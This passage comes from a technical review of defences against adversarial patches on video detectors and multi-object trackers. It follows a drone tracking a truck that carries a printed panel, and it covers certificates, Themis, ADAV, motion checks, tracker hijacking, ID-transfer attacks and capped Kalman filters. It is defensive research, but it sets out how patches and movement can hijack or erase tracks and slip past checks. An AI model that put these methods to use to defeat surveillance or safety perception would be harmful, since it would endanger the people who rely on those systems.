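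Z − Z_ε ≤ w · ψ(ε).

The function ψ limits how much the noise distributions around two inputs can differ when the inputs are a distance ε apart. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ,

ψ(ε) = erf(ε / (2√2 σ)),

where erf is the Gauss error function, which rises from 0 towards 1.

To prove the theorem, Kumar and colleagues replace the clean items in a window with altered ones, one at a time. Each replacement changes the expected score by at most ψ of the change to that item. An item appears in at most w windows, so it contributes at most w times to the total over the stream. Because ψ is concave (it rises ever more slowly), the bound is largest when the attacker spreads the budget evenly, which gives w · ψ(ε).

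With σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, ψ is about 0.04. A model that uses ten frames can lose up to 0.40 of its average score, and a model that uses two can lose up to 0.08. Using more frames therefore weakens the guarantee, although it may help on clean video.

The bound doesn't depend on the length of the stream, but the guarantee it gives for a track weakens as the stream gets longer. Suppose a two-frame model finds the truck in every frame of the clean video, even with the noise. Over ten seconds, or 300 frames, the attacker can cause at most 24 misses on average. Deleting a track with R = 60 takes at least 60 misses, and the probability of that many is at most 24/60, or 40%. If every detection is matched to the track, the track survives with a probability of at least 60%. Over a minute, the average number of misses can reach 144, and the same calculation gives no guarantee. For the ten-frame model,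 it gives none even over ten seconds.

Kumar and colleagues tested the theorem on spoken digits and on motion-sensor recordings of activities such as walking and sitting. In their main experiments, the model read windows of two items, each a vector of 4,000 audio values or 250 readings from six sensor channels. They attacked the models by altering each item either once or separately in every window. The noisy models' measured performance stayed above the certified bound, and shorter windows gave stronger certificates. The method needs only one noisy pass per prediction, while the usual noise-based certificates need up to about a million, so it could run on live video. They did not test video or patches, and they note that the bound may not be the best possible.

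The bound guarantees nothing for a patch. The 40-pixel panel can change a frame by a distance of about 69, while an average of 0.1 over 300 frames adds up to only 30, so that budget doesn't cover the panel in even one frame. If the panel can make its largest change in every frame, ε is 69 and ψ is practically 1. The theorem then limits the loss to w, which is at least 1, and no score can fall by more than 1 anyway. To bring the bound below 1 for a two-frame model, σ would have to be about 51 times the full range from black to white, and no detector could find a truck under that much noise.

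*Smooth-Reduce* (Joshi, Pham and colleagues, 2022) certifies video classifiers by pooling predictions over overlapping sub-videos. It adds noise to many copies of the sub-videos, combines the predictions within each copy by their maximum or mean, and derives a distance within which altering the video cannot change the label. The paper reports certificates on UCF-101, a set of short clips of human actions. If the right label wins in a share p of the noisy copies, the distance is σ times the normal quantile of p, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Even at p = 99.99%, this is only 3.7σ. A full-contrast panel in all 30 frames of a clip can alter the video by a distance of 379, so certifying against it would require σ above 100.

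### Using time without a proof

Most defences that use several frames claim no guarantee, and some gain little from temporal information even in empirical tests. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) tested simple filters on video classifiers, using 100 clips of human actions and attacks that make small changes across whole frames rather than adding a patch. Under a basic gradient attack, accuracy was 5.2% with no defence, 5.3% with the frames shuffled and 3.8% with a median filter over time. Rotating the picture raised it to 14.0%. A median filter also has an obvious weakness against patches, such as an adversarial panel on a truck. If the system aligns the frames on the truck, the panel is in the same place in all of them and the median preserves it.

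*Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) presents Themis, a system that relies on the fact that adversarial patches tend to cause strong responses in a small area of the detector's first layer. Themis finds such areas, masks them one at a time and reruns the detector each time. If masking one area gives a result that differs from all the others, Themis treats that area as the patch and keeps it masked.

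Searching every frame would take 3.3 times as long as ordinary detection. Themis therefore searches only every tenth frame, called a key frame. It carries the mask to the next nine frames using optical flow, which estimates how pixels move between frames. This reduces the extra time to 15–25%, depending on the detector. A second version carries over the key frame's cleaned internal features instead of the mask. It is faster, but its boxes are less accurate under strict overlap criteria, which could affect association.

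Han and colleagues tested Themis on videos of people walking indoors and outdoors in T-shirts printed with adversarial patches. An undefended detector found the people in 4.4% of cases. With Themis, the rate rose above 93.8%, and average precision rose from 0.03 to between 0.53 and 0.68 across the versions. No certified defence comes near these figures against a patch on the object itself. But the T-shirt patches came from earlier work and were not designed to evade Themis. Han and colleagues did test Themis against an attacker who knew about the defence, but only on still images from ImageNet. Themis still gave the right result for 82% of those images, and patches that avoided strong first-layer responses were far less effective. Nobody has reported what such an attacker could do on video, where a mistake in a key frame can carry over to the next nine frames. At R = 60, six failed key frames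 in a row would delete a track.

*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) presents ADAV, which compares the detector's output with its output half a second earlier. If the difference is large, ADAV finds the pixels that contributed most to it and masks them. On 100 driving videos with digitally inserted patches, ADAV raised average precision from 0.22 to 0.36; the undefended detector scored 0.46 on clean video. The comparison flagged 95% of frames with large patches and 52% of those with smaller ones.

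This method assumes that the first half-second is clean, or that another defence has cleaned it. In the tests, each patch appeared at least one second into the video. The truck's panel is there from the start, so the reference would already contain its effect. The method could also miss a panel that gradually becomes effective as the drone approaches, because the change in any half-second may be too small to fail the check, and the output of every frame that passes becomes a later reference. Mu did not test an attacker who knew the defence.

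The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues shows how much that omission can matter. It covers 11 defences, 13 attacks and 11 detectors, with 94,000 still images. None of the defences uses temporal information, so the benchmark can't be used to rank Themis or ADAV. When the attacks took the defence into account, some of the uncertified defences failed badly. SAC, which uses a second network to outline the patch, was easy to bypass. PAD, which relies on a large segmentation model, largely held up, but it takes about 30 seconds per image and tends to mistake people for patches in real scenes. Zheng and colleagues think PAD resisted partly because it is hard to optimise an attack through such a complex model, and a better attack method might overcome that.

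One of their results favours Themis. Defences that look for a general property of patches, such as unusually strong internal responses, resisted these attacks because suppressing the property also weakened the patch. Themis relies on a similar property, and Han and colleagues saw the same effect. Themis is therefore a reasonable choice in practice, but this evidence covers only the attacks that people have tried.

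The benchmark also compared certified and uncertified defences against one attack that did not adapt to them. With a single patch and the YOLOv3 detector, average precision was 32% without a defence, 69% with ObjectSeeker, which is certified, and 87% with NutNet, the best of the uncertified methods. Choosing a defence by these scores alone would favour NutNet, which has no proof of robustness.

The manufacturer may be able to use both ObjectSeeker and Themis. ObjectSeeker's proof holds for any base boxes, so the manufacturer could produce them with Themis and leave the masked copies as they are. Certified recall would stay the same, and the system would probably find the truck in many more of the uncertified frames. But the manufacturer must not apply Themis to the frame before ObjectSeeker makes its masked copies, because the attacker could then influence where Themis places its mask, and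 so change pixels outside the patch.

### Checking whether the motion makes sense

Video also lets a defence check whether an object's motion fits its label. PercepGuard, by Man and colleagues, feeds a sequence of an object's bounding boxes to a second network, which predicts the object's class from their sizes and movement. The system raises an alarm if this prediction disagrees with the detector's label. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which proposes a competing defence, tested PercepGuard on 147 sequences in which an attack made the detector label cars as pedestrians. PercepGuard's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.781, slightly below the competing defence's 0.812 to 0.834.

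If the panel hides the truck, these checks have no boxes to examine, so they don't address the main threat to the track. They might catch an attack that corrupts the track without ending it, such as the shrinking boxes that drew drones towards their target in the tests by Xie and colleagues. Xie and colleagues also tested the checks, first against an attack designed without considering them and then against one designed to take them into account. The table shows how often each check raised an alarm, averaged over four trackers.

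| Check | Ordinary tracking | Attack that ignored the check | Attack that took it into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

VOGUES compares the tracker's box with a separate detector's box and also checks whether the person's pose changes naturally. The attack set off its alarm 52.4% of the time, but an ordinary umbrella did so 66.3% of the time, so an alarm is not a reliable sign of an attack. A third check, VisionGuard, monitors the drone's own motion, and it missed the attack at every alarm threshold tried. When the attacker avoided the checks, its success rate changed by less than ten percentage points for most trackers and rose for one.

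Checks across frames can also miss attacks on driving systems. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 scenes in which an attack had shifted the boxes slightly. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) reports a 98% success rate in detecting fake cars by their motion. It leaves attacks over consecutive frames, which would include a persistent panel, to future work.

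All of these checks except VisionGuard take their evidence from the sensor under attack. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, studied a military case in which a separate sensor measures motion. A shore camera classifies approaching boats, radar tracks their movement, and the system raises an alarm if a boat moves or approaches the protected site faster than 95% of ordinary boats of its apparent class. In tests with printed patterns on the hull, the patches hid hostile craft from the camera in up to 29% of attempts but never made one look like a harmless boat in 420 attempts. A hidden craft still leaves a radar track with no matching camera detection, which is a reason for an alarm.

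The motion check is meant to catch craft physically disguised as harmless boats. The closing-speed check raised an alarm for 94% to 95% of simulated attackers that posed as recreational boats and headed straight for the site at 15 to 20 knots. With both checks in use, the system also flagged 4.9% of ordinary approaches overall and 12.3% of those by recreational boats. The tests used recorded ship-transponder data in place of radar and assumed that the radar could not be deceived.

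Reifschneider also considered an attacker who knows the limits and stays below them. The system misses that attacker, but the approach from six nautical miles then takes at least about 31 minutes. A printed pattern can't remove the need to move slowly. For the truck, a radar that measures moving vehicles could provide a similar check. If the camera's track ends while the radar still detects a vehicle moving along that stretch of road, the operator has good reason to suspect the panel, although the radar alone may not be enough to tell whether it is the same truck.

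## Protecting the step that links detections into tracks

If a patch hides the truck, the tracker has no detection to correct its prediction, so the track continues along its predicted path. If the patch shifts the truck's box instead, the Kalman filter uses the wrong position as a measurement and adjusts the track's speed to fit it. A certificate against hiding guarantees that some box overlaps the truck, but it doesn't limit how far that box is shifted or how many false boxes appear beside it. The track can therefore drift off the truck even if every frame is certified.

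### How a certified frame can corrupt a track

Suppose the truck is 400 metres away and ObjectSeeker finds its exact box, 100 by 50 pixels, in every masked copy of the frame. In the full frame, the panel makes the detector draw a box of the same size 39 pixels further along the road. The shifted box covers 61% of the correct one, just over ObjectSeeker's limit of 60%, so the defence deletes the correct box as a duplicate. The certificate still holds because the remaining box covers 61% of the truck. If the tracker has predicted the truck's position exactly, the shifted box has an IoU of 61/139, or 0.44, with the prediction, which is high enough for the association step to accept it.

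The effect on the track depends on the filter's gains. Let δ be the detected position minus the predicted one, and suppose that in each frame the filter adds 0.5δ to the predicted position and 0.2δ to the speed. One shifted box then leaves a position error of 19.5 pixels and a speed error of 7.8 pixels per frame. The truck's own box can match only while the prediction is within about 54 pixels of it. If detections then stop, the error is 50.7 pixels in the fourth frame and 58.5 in the fifth, so the tracker loses the truck after a gap of four frames. With no false box and the truck braking at 5 metres per second squared, losing it took a gap of 31 frames.

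A track can also go wrong even when the output includes the correct box. Association favors the box that overlaps the prediction most, and predictions are never perfect. Suppose the prediction is one pixel ahead of the truck and a false box is slightly less than one pixel ahead of the prediction. The tracker matches the false box, and the track moves away from the truck. If this happens in every frame, the error nearly doubles with each one, and by the eighth frame the truck's own box is too far away to match. None of the attacks described here places boxes this precisely, but a proof has to rule out any attack that could.

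The composition rule requires frames that are both certified and matched. A hiding certificate can't guarantee that a frame is matched when false boxes are possible, so the claim about the truck, which requires the track to keep its identity, also requires a limit on false and shifted boxes.

### Displacing a track takes only a few frames

With R = 60, an attacker must hide an object for 60 consecutive frames to make its track disappear. An attack with an independent 98% chance of working in each frame would manage this only 30% of the time (0.98⁶⁰). Jia and colleagues found that displacing the track, which they call tracker hijacking, took two to three consecutive frames on average. With three attacked frames, hijacking succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with at most 25% for hiding alone.

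They tested the attack on 20 driving clips, chosen by hand from 100 random ones. In ten clips the attack moved the track of a parked vehicle into the road, and in the other ten it moved the track of a vehicle ahead out of the way. An attack counted as successful if the vehicle's real box no longer matched any track once the attack had stopped. The tracker then leaves the real vehicle out of its output for the H frames it needs to start a new track. Hijacking took about as few frames with the smaller values of R and H as with the larger ones.

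These figures assume that the attacker can put the false box where they want it. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) pointed out that the tests by Jia and colleagues relied on false boxes set by hand. The earlier method for generating patches, as reproduced in *ControlLoc*, hijacked the track in about 21% of digital tests and in none of the tests with a real car. The new attack in *ControlLoc* succeeded in 98.1% of digital tests across four detectors and four trackers, and needed 2.8 frames on average. With a 32-inch screen on the back of a real car, it succeeded in 79% of tests across sunny, cloudy and night conditions.

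The screen matters because the attack has to shift the box in one frame and hide it in the next few. Ma and colleagues don't think an unchanging printed patch is enough for this. Their results therefore show that a free-patch attacker, which the truck's claim covers, can hijack a track, but they don't show that a fixed panel can. They also filmed the car from the road, not from the air.

Checks on motion did little to stop the attack, since a hijacked track still moves like a vehicle. PercepGuard missed 98.8% of the attacks, and VOGUES raised false alarms in 95% of ordinary cases with several objects to track. A second sensor helped if the system relied on it. In Apollo, LiDAR could often correct the false boxes when it was the main sensor, but when the camera was the main sensor, the attack still worked 76.8% of the time.

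### Losing an identity without a false box

A tracker can confuse two objects even when every box is correct. Wang, Man and colleagues (2025) showed in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* that a person can transfer an identity number to someone else by movement alone. If someone changes speed abruptly near another person, the tracker's constant-velocity prediction can end up closer to the other person. Because association maximizes the total overlap between predicted and detected boxes, it may then swap the two tracks.

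In simulations where software steered the attacker, the transfer succeeded in every run against SORT. Against five other trackers, whose design the attacker did not know, it succeeded in 45% to 93% of runs, depending on the tracker and the scene. When people simply crossed paths, the same trackers made such errors in at most 16% of runs. Real people reproducing the movements succeeded in 0% to 45% of attempts. StrongSORT, which adapts its filter's noise setting, resisted these attempts in all but one condition, where 15% succeeded.

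No patch certificate addresses this attack, because it alters no pixels. The operator's truck would need a similar vehicle close by, which is common in a convoy or at a junction. Comparing appearances helps some trackers. When the two people dressed differently, the attack's success rate against BoT-SORT fell from 37.5% to 17.5% in one scene, but it still succeeded against Deep OC-SORT in at least 20% of attempts in every scene. Two trucks of the same model would be harder to tell apart. Wang and colleagues suggest adding depth measurements from LiDAR or a second camera. They also suggest tuning the filter for abrupt movement, but warn that this could cause more identity errors in ordinary tracking.

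Some newer trackers replace the Kalman filter with a neural network that carries a learned description of each object from one frame to the next. Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues attacked five such trackers in *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (April 2026). In one example, altering a single frame made MeMOTR drop every track. It didn't begin creating new ones until 15 frames later, even though the frames in between were clean. On MOT20, a set of videos of dense crowds, one attack lowered MeMOTR's HOTA, a combined score for detection and association, from 69.6 to 37.7. The learned description isn't always the weakest point, though. On the less crowded MOT17 videos, older attacks that don't target it lowered the score of another tracker, MOTR, by about as much as the new ones did.

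Bouzidi and colleagues made small changes across whole frames or simulated interference with the camera. Neither attack uses a patch, so their results fall outside the truck's threat model and don't show that a panel could do the same. The results do show why the composition rule can't be applied to these trackers as it stands. The rule relies on one good frame to reset the count of misses to zero, but a good frame doesn't necessarily repair a corrupted memory.

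### Capping the correction

A search found only one defence with a claimed certificate for this step. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Certifiable Security Patch for Object Tracking in Self-Driving Systems*, changed how the Kalman filter uses a detection. (The "patch" in their title is a software fix.) They first used a simulator to hijack a track in Apollo, even though it combined a camera with LiDAR. Manipulating the LiDAR boxes was enough because Apollo relies mainly on them to match and keep tracks.

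Pan and colleagues trace the weakness to two features of the filter. First, it assumes that detection errors are random noise around the true position, whereas an attacker can shift every box the same way. Second, they write that it gives a detection more weight the further it lies from the prediction. This conflicts with the equations in their appendix, where the gain K depends on the variances and not on the detection's position. But the correction Kδ does grow in proportion to the deviation δ, and nothing limits it.

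Their remedy is to replace δ with a capped deviation:

φ(δ) = δ if |δ| ≤ δ_max, and otherwise δ_max with the sign of δ.

The filter then computes p_new = p̂ + Kφ(δ). It handles deviations up to δ_max as before and treats larger ones as δ_max. To set δ_max, the tracker records recent deviations for all the objects it follows, separately for each axis. It discards extreme values, fits a Gamma distribution to the rest, and takes the value that 95% of deviations should stay below.

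Learning the cap from recent data is risky for a drone that follows one truck, because most of those data come from the truck. A panel that makes the truck's box jitter from the start could widen the cap, even if the extremes are discarded. The filter's uncertainty estimate is a poor substitute. *CANMOT* (Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram, 2026) found severe overconfidence in standard Kalman trackers on nuScenes, so a cap based on that estimate could be much too tight. A fixed cap based on the detector's measured noise and the truck's maximum acceleration would avoid both problems.

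### What the propositions establish

In the attack model of Pan and colleagues, the attacker shifts the target's box by λ in a share s of T frames and hides it in a share h, in any order. They find that the worst order is to do all the shifting first and all the hiding immediately afterwards. Their first proposition states that, without the cap, the largest error in the track grows like

(λ/β) · Θ(e^(−βsT)) · hT,

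where β is a positive constant that depends on the filter, and Θ leaves out constant factors. With the cap, the expression is the same except that δ_max replaces λ. Another proposition states that the cap has no effect on the track when there is no attack.

The certificate therefore concerns relative growth. If the attacker shifts the box by 40 pixels and the cap is 3, the error should grow 3/40 as fast as it would without the cap. The propositions give no limit in pixels or metres, and the expression still grows with the number of hidden frames. The propositions also cover only one axis, treat time as continuous, assume that large detection errors are rare, and leave out association and other objects.

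Two steps in the proofs don't hold as written. The proof that the cap has no effect without an attack assumes that ordinary deviations above δ_max are too rare to matter. But δ_max is set so that about 5% of ordinary deviations exceed it, which at 30 frames per second means one or two per second on each axis. The proof for the attacked case reuses this step. The exponential term is also wrong, because adding up the effect of the shifts gives (λ/β)(1 − e^(−βsT)), which rises as the attacker shifts more frames, whereas the published expression falls. The cap may still reduce drift as claimed, but a manufacturer shouldn't cite these propositions as proof that it does.

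### What a cap buys and what it costs

A weaker but sound bound follows directly from the capping rule, since no detection can move the track by more than the capped correction. The calculation below is not from Pan and colleagues. It uses the same gains as before, 0.5 for position and 0.2 for speed, and a fixed cap of c pixels on δ. If the track starts out exactly right and the attacker controls the matched box for m frames in a row, the errors are at most

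position: 0.5cm + 0.1cm(m − 1), speed: 0.2cm.

With c = 3 and m = 9, the position is off by at most 35.1 pixels and the speed by at most 5.4 pixels per frame. If the attack then stops, the error keeps growing for a few frames because the cap also limits the corrections from correct boxes. The error peaks at about 51 pixels, just within the 54-pixel limit for a match, and the track recovers. After ten shifted frames, the track does not recover because the third correct box is 55 pixels from the prediction.

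The cap also limits the change in the filter's speed estimate to 0.2c pixels per frame in each frame. In the truck example, one metre spans 20 pixels at 400 metres, so this limit can be converted to a physical acceleration. The table shows both effects.

| Cap on the deviation | Shifted frames in a row that the track survives | Hardest braking it can follow at 30 frames per second | Hardest braking it can follow at 10 frames per second |
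|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | No limit from the cap | No limit from the cap |
| 20 pixels | 2 | 180 m/s² | 20 m/s² |
| 10 pixels | 4 | 90 m/s² | 10 m/s² |
| 5 pixels | 7 | 45 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| 3 pixels | 9 | 27 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| 1 pixel | 16 | 9 m/s² | 1 m/s² |

Without a cap, the tracker loses the truck after two shifted frames, close to the two to three that Jia and colleagues measured. At 30 frames per second, a 3-pixel cap seems a good compromise, since it allows for braking at 27 metres per second squared, far harder than any truck can brake. A 1-pixel cap would also allow for hard braking, but it would clip much of the detector's ordinary jitter.

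At 10 frames per second, the same 3-pixel cap is dangerous. If the truck brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the filter can't reduce its speed estimate fast enough, and its prediction runs further and further ahead of the truck. In the 18th frame, after 1.8 seconds, the prediction is 60 pixels off and the match fails, even though the detector has found the truck perfectly in every frame and there has been no attack. The cap must therefore be set for both the frame rate and the range, because at 100 metres the same braking covers four times as many pixels.

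Even at 30 frames per second, the cap slows recovery after a gap in detections. Suppose the truck brakes at 5 metres per second squared throughout a 20-frame gap and keeps braking afterwards. When detections resume, its predicted position is 24.5 pixels too far ahead. An uncapped filter cuts this error to below 6 pixels in two frames, while a filter with a 3-pixel cap takes ten. Until the error shrinks, the tracker is more likely to match the truck to a false box or another vehicle.

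If the panel can shift the box in frame after frame, the cap also only adds a delay. Nine frames last 0.3 seconds, and the panel is in view for all ten seconds that the truck's claim covers. One correct detection doesn't fully repair the track, because the speed error remains. To guarantee the truck's identity, the manufacturer would still have to prove that runs of shifted boxes are short and that enough correct matches follow each run.

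### Results on four trackers

Pan and colleagues tested their adaptive cap on the 21 labelled driving sequences in KITTI. They attacked two trackers that use camera images and two that work in three dimensions, and measured how far each attack displaced the target's track.

| Tracker | Largest error without the cap | Largest error with the cap | Average error without the cap | Average error with the cap |
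|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera tracker from Jia and colleagues | 413 pixels | 196 pixels | 30.9 pixels | 25.7 pixels |
| Apollo, camera | 126 pixels | 91 pixels | 37.2 pixels | 27.1 pixels |
| AB3DMOT, 3D | 1.71 m | 0.58 m | 0.27 m | 0.09 m |
| Apollo, 3D | 4.53 m | 0.30 m | 0.79 m | 0.05 m |

The 3D results are good. With the cap in place, no attack moved a car's track by 0.895 metres or more, which Pan and colleagues count as dangerous because it is enough to make the car seem to be off a local road. But these attacks hid the box for at most five frames, far fewer than R = 60 allows. The camera results are more relevant to the drone but much weaker. An error of 196 pixels is almost twice the length of the truck's box at 400 metres.

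A tighter cap also made ordinary tracking worse. Pan and colleagues varied the share of deviations that should fall below δ_max and measured MOTA, a score that falls with missed objects, false tracks and identity switches. On AB3DMOT, lowering that share from 95% to 90% reduced the largest error under attack from 0.58 to 0.42 metres, but MOTA dropped from 0.854 to 0.554. Raising it to 99% improved MOTA only slightly, to 0.863, and let the largest error grow to 1.27 metres. KITTI's low frame rate of 10 frames per second may partly explain why a small tightening lowered MOTA so much.

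They acknowledge that an abrupt stop or swerve would exceed the cap, but argue that the filter would soon adapt because detections continue. The truck example supports this at 30 frames per second but not at 10, and they report no separate test of sudden manoeuvres. Processing speed could be another obstacle. In their unoptimised version of Apollo's 3D tracker, the cap cut the rate from 280–842 frames per second to 23–65, not counting the detector.

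The method is not designed to prevent identity switches, and it barely changed how long a target's track went unmatched: the average went from 238 frames to 248 in the camera tracker from Jia and colleagues. Pan and colleagues also warn that an attacker who can create false boxes or control the boxes of several objects might get around the cap. The cap could make it easier to transfer an identity by movement alone, because that attack relies on predictions that lag behind real changes of speed, and a capped filter takes longer to catch up.

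## Verifying networks that read several frames at once

The composition rule counts the frames in which a proof succeeds, so it needs a detector that processes each frame separately. Some networks instead take a whole clip, perhaps a second of video, as one input and return a single answer, such as whether the target is a truck or a bus, or whether it is turning. These networks have no per-frame output to certify, and a change in one frame can affect the answer for the clip, so a proof has to cover all the frames together.

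Most networks in this research are 3D convolutional networks. An ordinary convolution computes each output from a small square of pixels and uses the same weights everywhere in the image. A 3D convolution computes each output from a block of pixels spanning several consecutive frames, so it can respond to motion.

### Carrying ranges through a network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number in the network with a range. If a pixel has the value 0.40 and the attacker can change it by at most 0.01, its range is 0.39 to 0.41. For a layer that computes z = Wx + b, the midpoints c and radii r of the ranges become

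c_new = Wc + b, r_new = |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix of weights without their minus signs. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so IBP applies it to both ends of each range. If the lowest possible score for "truck" at the last layer is above the highest possible score for every other label, no permitted change can alter the answer.

IBP is fast, but its ranges are often much too wide because it doesn't account for different values depending on the same pixel. If two values both equal the pixel above, their difference is always zero, but IBP gives it a range of −0.02 to 0.02. These errors build up from layer to layer. Clips make the problem worse because they have so many inputs. Thirty colour frames of 32 by 32 pixels contain 92,160 numbers, compared with 3,072 for one frame.

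### Tying a change across frames

Spatio-Temporal Bound Propagation (STBP), which Varghese and colleagues published in June 2026, narrows these ranges by linking changes across frames. A sticker that stays in view changes every frame in a similar way, so STBP can require a pixel to change by the same amount in each one. It can also limit each change to ε and keep pixels outside a chosen region fixed.

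Consider a first-layer kernel that reads one pixel in three consecutive frames with weights 0.5, −0.4 and 0.2. If the pixel changes by δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃, the output moves by

0.5δ₁ − 0.4δ₂ + 0.2δ₃.

An attacker who can change each frame independently raises the pixel by ε in the first and third frames and lowers it by ε in the second, which moves the output by (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2)ε = 1.1ε. If the same change δ must apply to all three frames, the output moves by (0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2)δ, which is at most 0.3ε.

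The general theorem adds up the weights of all the inputs that share a change. If the sum for change r is α_r and that change is limited to ε_r, the output always lies within

z_clean ± Σ ε_r|α_r|.

These limits are exact for the first layer, since the attacker can reach either end by making every change full size with the appropriate sign. They improve on IBP only because weights of opposite sign cancel. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, which all have the same sign, both methods would give a radius of 1.1ε.

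The gain was much smaller in a trained network than in this example. On a model that reads ten-frame clips of handwritten digits from MNIST, Varghese and colleagues found that STBP's ranges were about 1.2 times narrower than IBP's after the first layer and 1.16 to 1.23 times narrower in later layers. After the first ReLU, STBP no longer tracks which values share a cause, so tying the frames gives no further gain.

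For the remaining layers, a user can choose between IBP and a bound based on Lipschitz constants. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the most by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Multiplying the constants of the later layers gives L. If the first layer has d outputs and the largest radius among them is r, every final score stays within

L · √d · r

of its value at the midpoint. The factor √d converts a limit on each output into a limit on the distance between two sets of outputs. With d = 10,000, L = 1 and r = 0.3ε, a score can move by 30ε. "Truck" must then lead by more than 60ε, because its score might fall while another rises. With r = 1.1ε it would need a lead of 220ε. The method suits networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants, and in the MNIST tests it gave the best results of the sound options.

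### Results on small clips

The main test on real video used UCF-101, a dataset of human actions. Varghese and colleagues shrank the frames to 32 by 32 pixels and kept five of the 101 classes. Their network reads 30 frames and has two convolutional and three fully connected layers. It labels 74.41% of the 500 test clips correctly, so no method could certify more than that. The table gives the share of clips that the network labels correctly and the method certifies. The second column assumes pixel values from 0 to 1. CROWN-IBP is a tighter variant of IBP that also uses linear bounds.

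| ε | Change in levels out of 255 | IBP | CROWN-IBP | STBP with Lipschitz bounds | The same, patch only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.6% |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 0% | 0% | 7.3% | 12.3% |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 0% | 2.07% | 18.36% | 19.36% |
| 0.0001 | 0.026 | 20.03% | 49.93% | 48.6% | 61.9% |
| 0.00001 | 0.0026 | 26.36% | 63.48% | 67.3% | 71.81% |

The paper's headline result is certified accuracy up to 1.7 times that of IBP. This matches the smaller MNIST model, where certified accuracy at ε = 0.0001 rises from 53.2% to 92%, but on UCF-101 the ratio at the same ε is 3.1. These comparisons change several things at once. The best-scoring version ties the frames, uses Lipschitz bounds and, going by the column headings, is the only one that limits the changes to a patch. Without that limit, STBP does slightly worse than CROWN-IBP at ε = 0.0001. Tying the frames probably accounts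 for a small part of the gain, since it narrowed the MNIST ranges by a factor of only about 1.2.

Limiting the changes to a patch made a larger difference on driving video from Udacity, where a similar network chooses between three classes of steering angle. At ε = 0.01, STBP certified none of the clips when the whole frame could change, but 84.24% when only a patch could, which is every clip the network labelled correctly. At ε = 0.1, it certified 7.24% of clips with changes limited to a patch.

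Varghese and colleagues also released ST-Bench, a set of verification problems built from driving and activity videos. An object detector finds the objects in each frame, and a file records how their bounding boxes move through the clip. The attacker may change only the pixels inside those boxes. For the truck, the attacker would control the whole box, about three times the area of the panel, but one proof would cover every position of the panel within the box.

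### Whether a shared change makes the attacker weaker

Varghese and colleagues make two incompatible claims about their attacker. When discussing related work, they write that the attack may be weaker than in earlier methods. When explaining why their certified values of ε are so small, they call an attacker who makes shared changes strictly more powerful than one who changes each pixel independently.

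The first statement is right when ε is the same for both. An attacker who can change every frame independently can also make the same change in all of them, so the shared changes are a subset of the independent ones. The paper's proof that STBP is tighter than IBP depends on this, because it takes the maximum over a smaller set of changes.

A certificate has to hold against the worst changes an attacker can choose. The second statement would make sense if the independent changes were random noise instead. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, independent noise of standard deviation σ in each frame moves the output by about 0.67σ because the noise partly cancels, while the same noise repeated in all three frames moves it by 1.1σ.

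A shared-change certificate is easier to obtain and covers less. It doesn't cover the free-patch attacker in the truck's claim, and a stronger attacker can't explain the small values of ε. Varghese and colleagues give two other reasons that are more convincing. A clip has many more values to change than a single image, and 3D convolutions mix them in ways that widen the ranges.

### What a printed panel would require

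A printed panel can change a pixel by far more than these values of ε. If the truck's roof has a brightness of 0.3 and a white square on the panel has 0.8, the change is 0.5, which is 50 times the ε of 0.01 at which STBP certified 12.3% of the UCF-101 clips. To allow any content on the panel, ε would have to be 1. The Lipschitz bound grows in proportion to ε, so "truck" would need a lead 100 times as large as at ε = 0.01. Only 2.6% of clips were certified at ε = 0.1, so probably almost none would be certified at ε = 1.

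The results in the last three rows of the UCF-101 table cover even less than they seem to. In 8-bit video, the smallest possible change to a pixel is one level, or about 0.004. If the network took this video directly, a certificate for ε = 0.001 would cover only the original clip. Shrinking the frames can produce smaller steps, because each new pixel combines about 75 original ones. If the program averages them, ε = 0.001 allows one of those 75 pixels to change by about 19 levels. The certificate could then cover slight sensor noise, but not a panel.

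The requirement that the change be identical in every frame is also a problem. Suppose a shadow halves the contrast between the panel and the roof in the middle frame. The changes are then ε, 0.5ε and ε, and the kernel's output moves by

0.5ε − 0.2ε + 0.2ε = 0.5ε.

This is outside the certified limit of 0.3ε, although no pixel has changed by more than ε, so the certificate doesn't apply to this clip. Movement has the same effect, because tying a pixel position across frames describes a mark on the lens, whereas a panel on a moving truck covers different pixels in each frame. The manufacturer would have to tie pixels that show the same point on the truck, and even an alignment error of a fraction of a pixel would break the equality at any sharp edge in the print.

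A small tolerance could fix this. If each frame's change may differ from the shared one by up to ρ, the radius for the example kernel becomes 0.3ε + 1.1ρ. With ρ = 0.1ε, the radius is 0.41ε, still much better than 1.1ε. This follows from the same argument as the paper's theorem, but Varghese and colleagues don't test it. A high-contrast panel in changing light would need a large ρ, which would shrink the advantage.

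Shrinking the image is also a problem. If the manufacturer reduced the drone's whole frame to 32 by 32 pixels, a truck 400 metres away would be less than two pixels long. If it instead cropped a 120-by-120-pixel area around the truck and shrank that, the truck would measure about 27 by 13 pixels and the panel about 11 by 11, slightly larger than the largest patch in the MNIST tests.

For the small changes STBP covers, a certificate computed on the received clip also holds for the clean one, because the reverse of a permitted change is also permitted. Most of the masking defences lack this practical advantage. Checking a 30-frame UCF-101 clip took about a third of a second, so a system could run the check during operation. But the result is only a label for the clip, with no position for the tracker to use.

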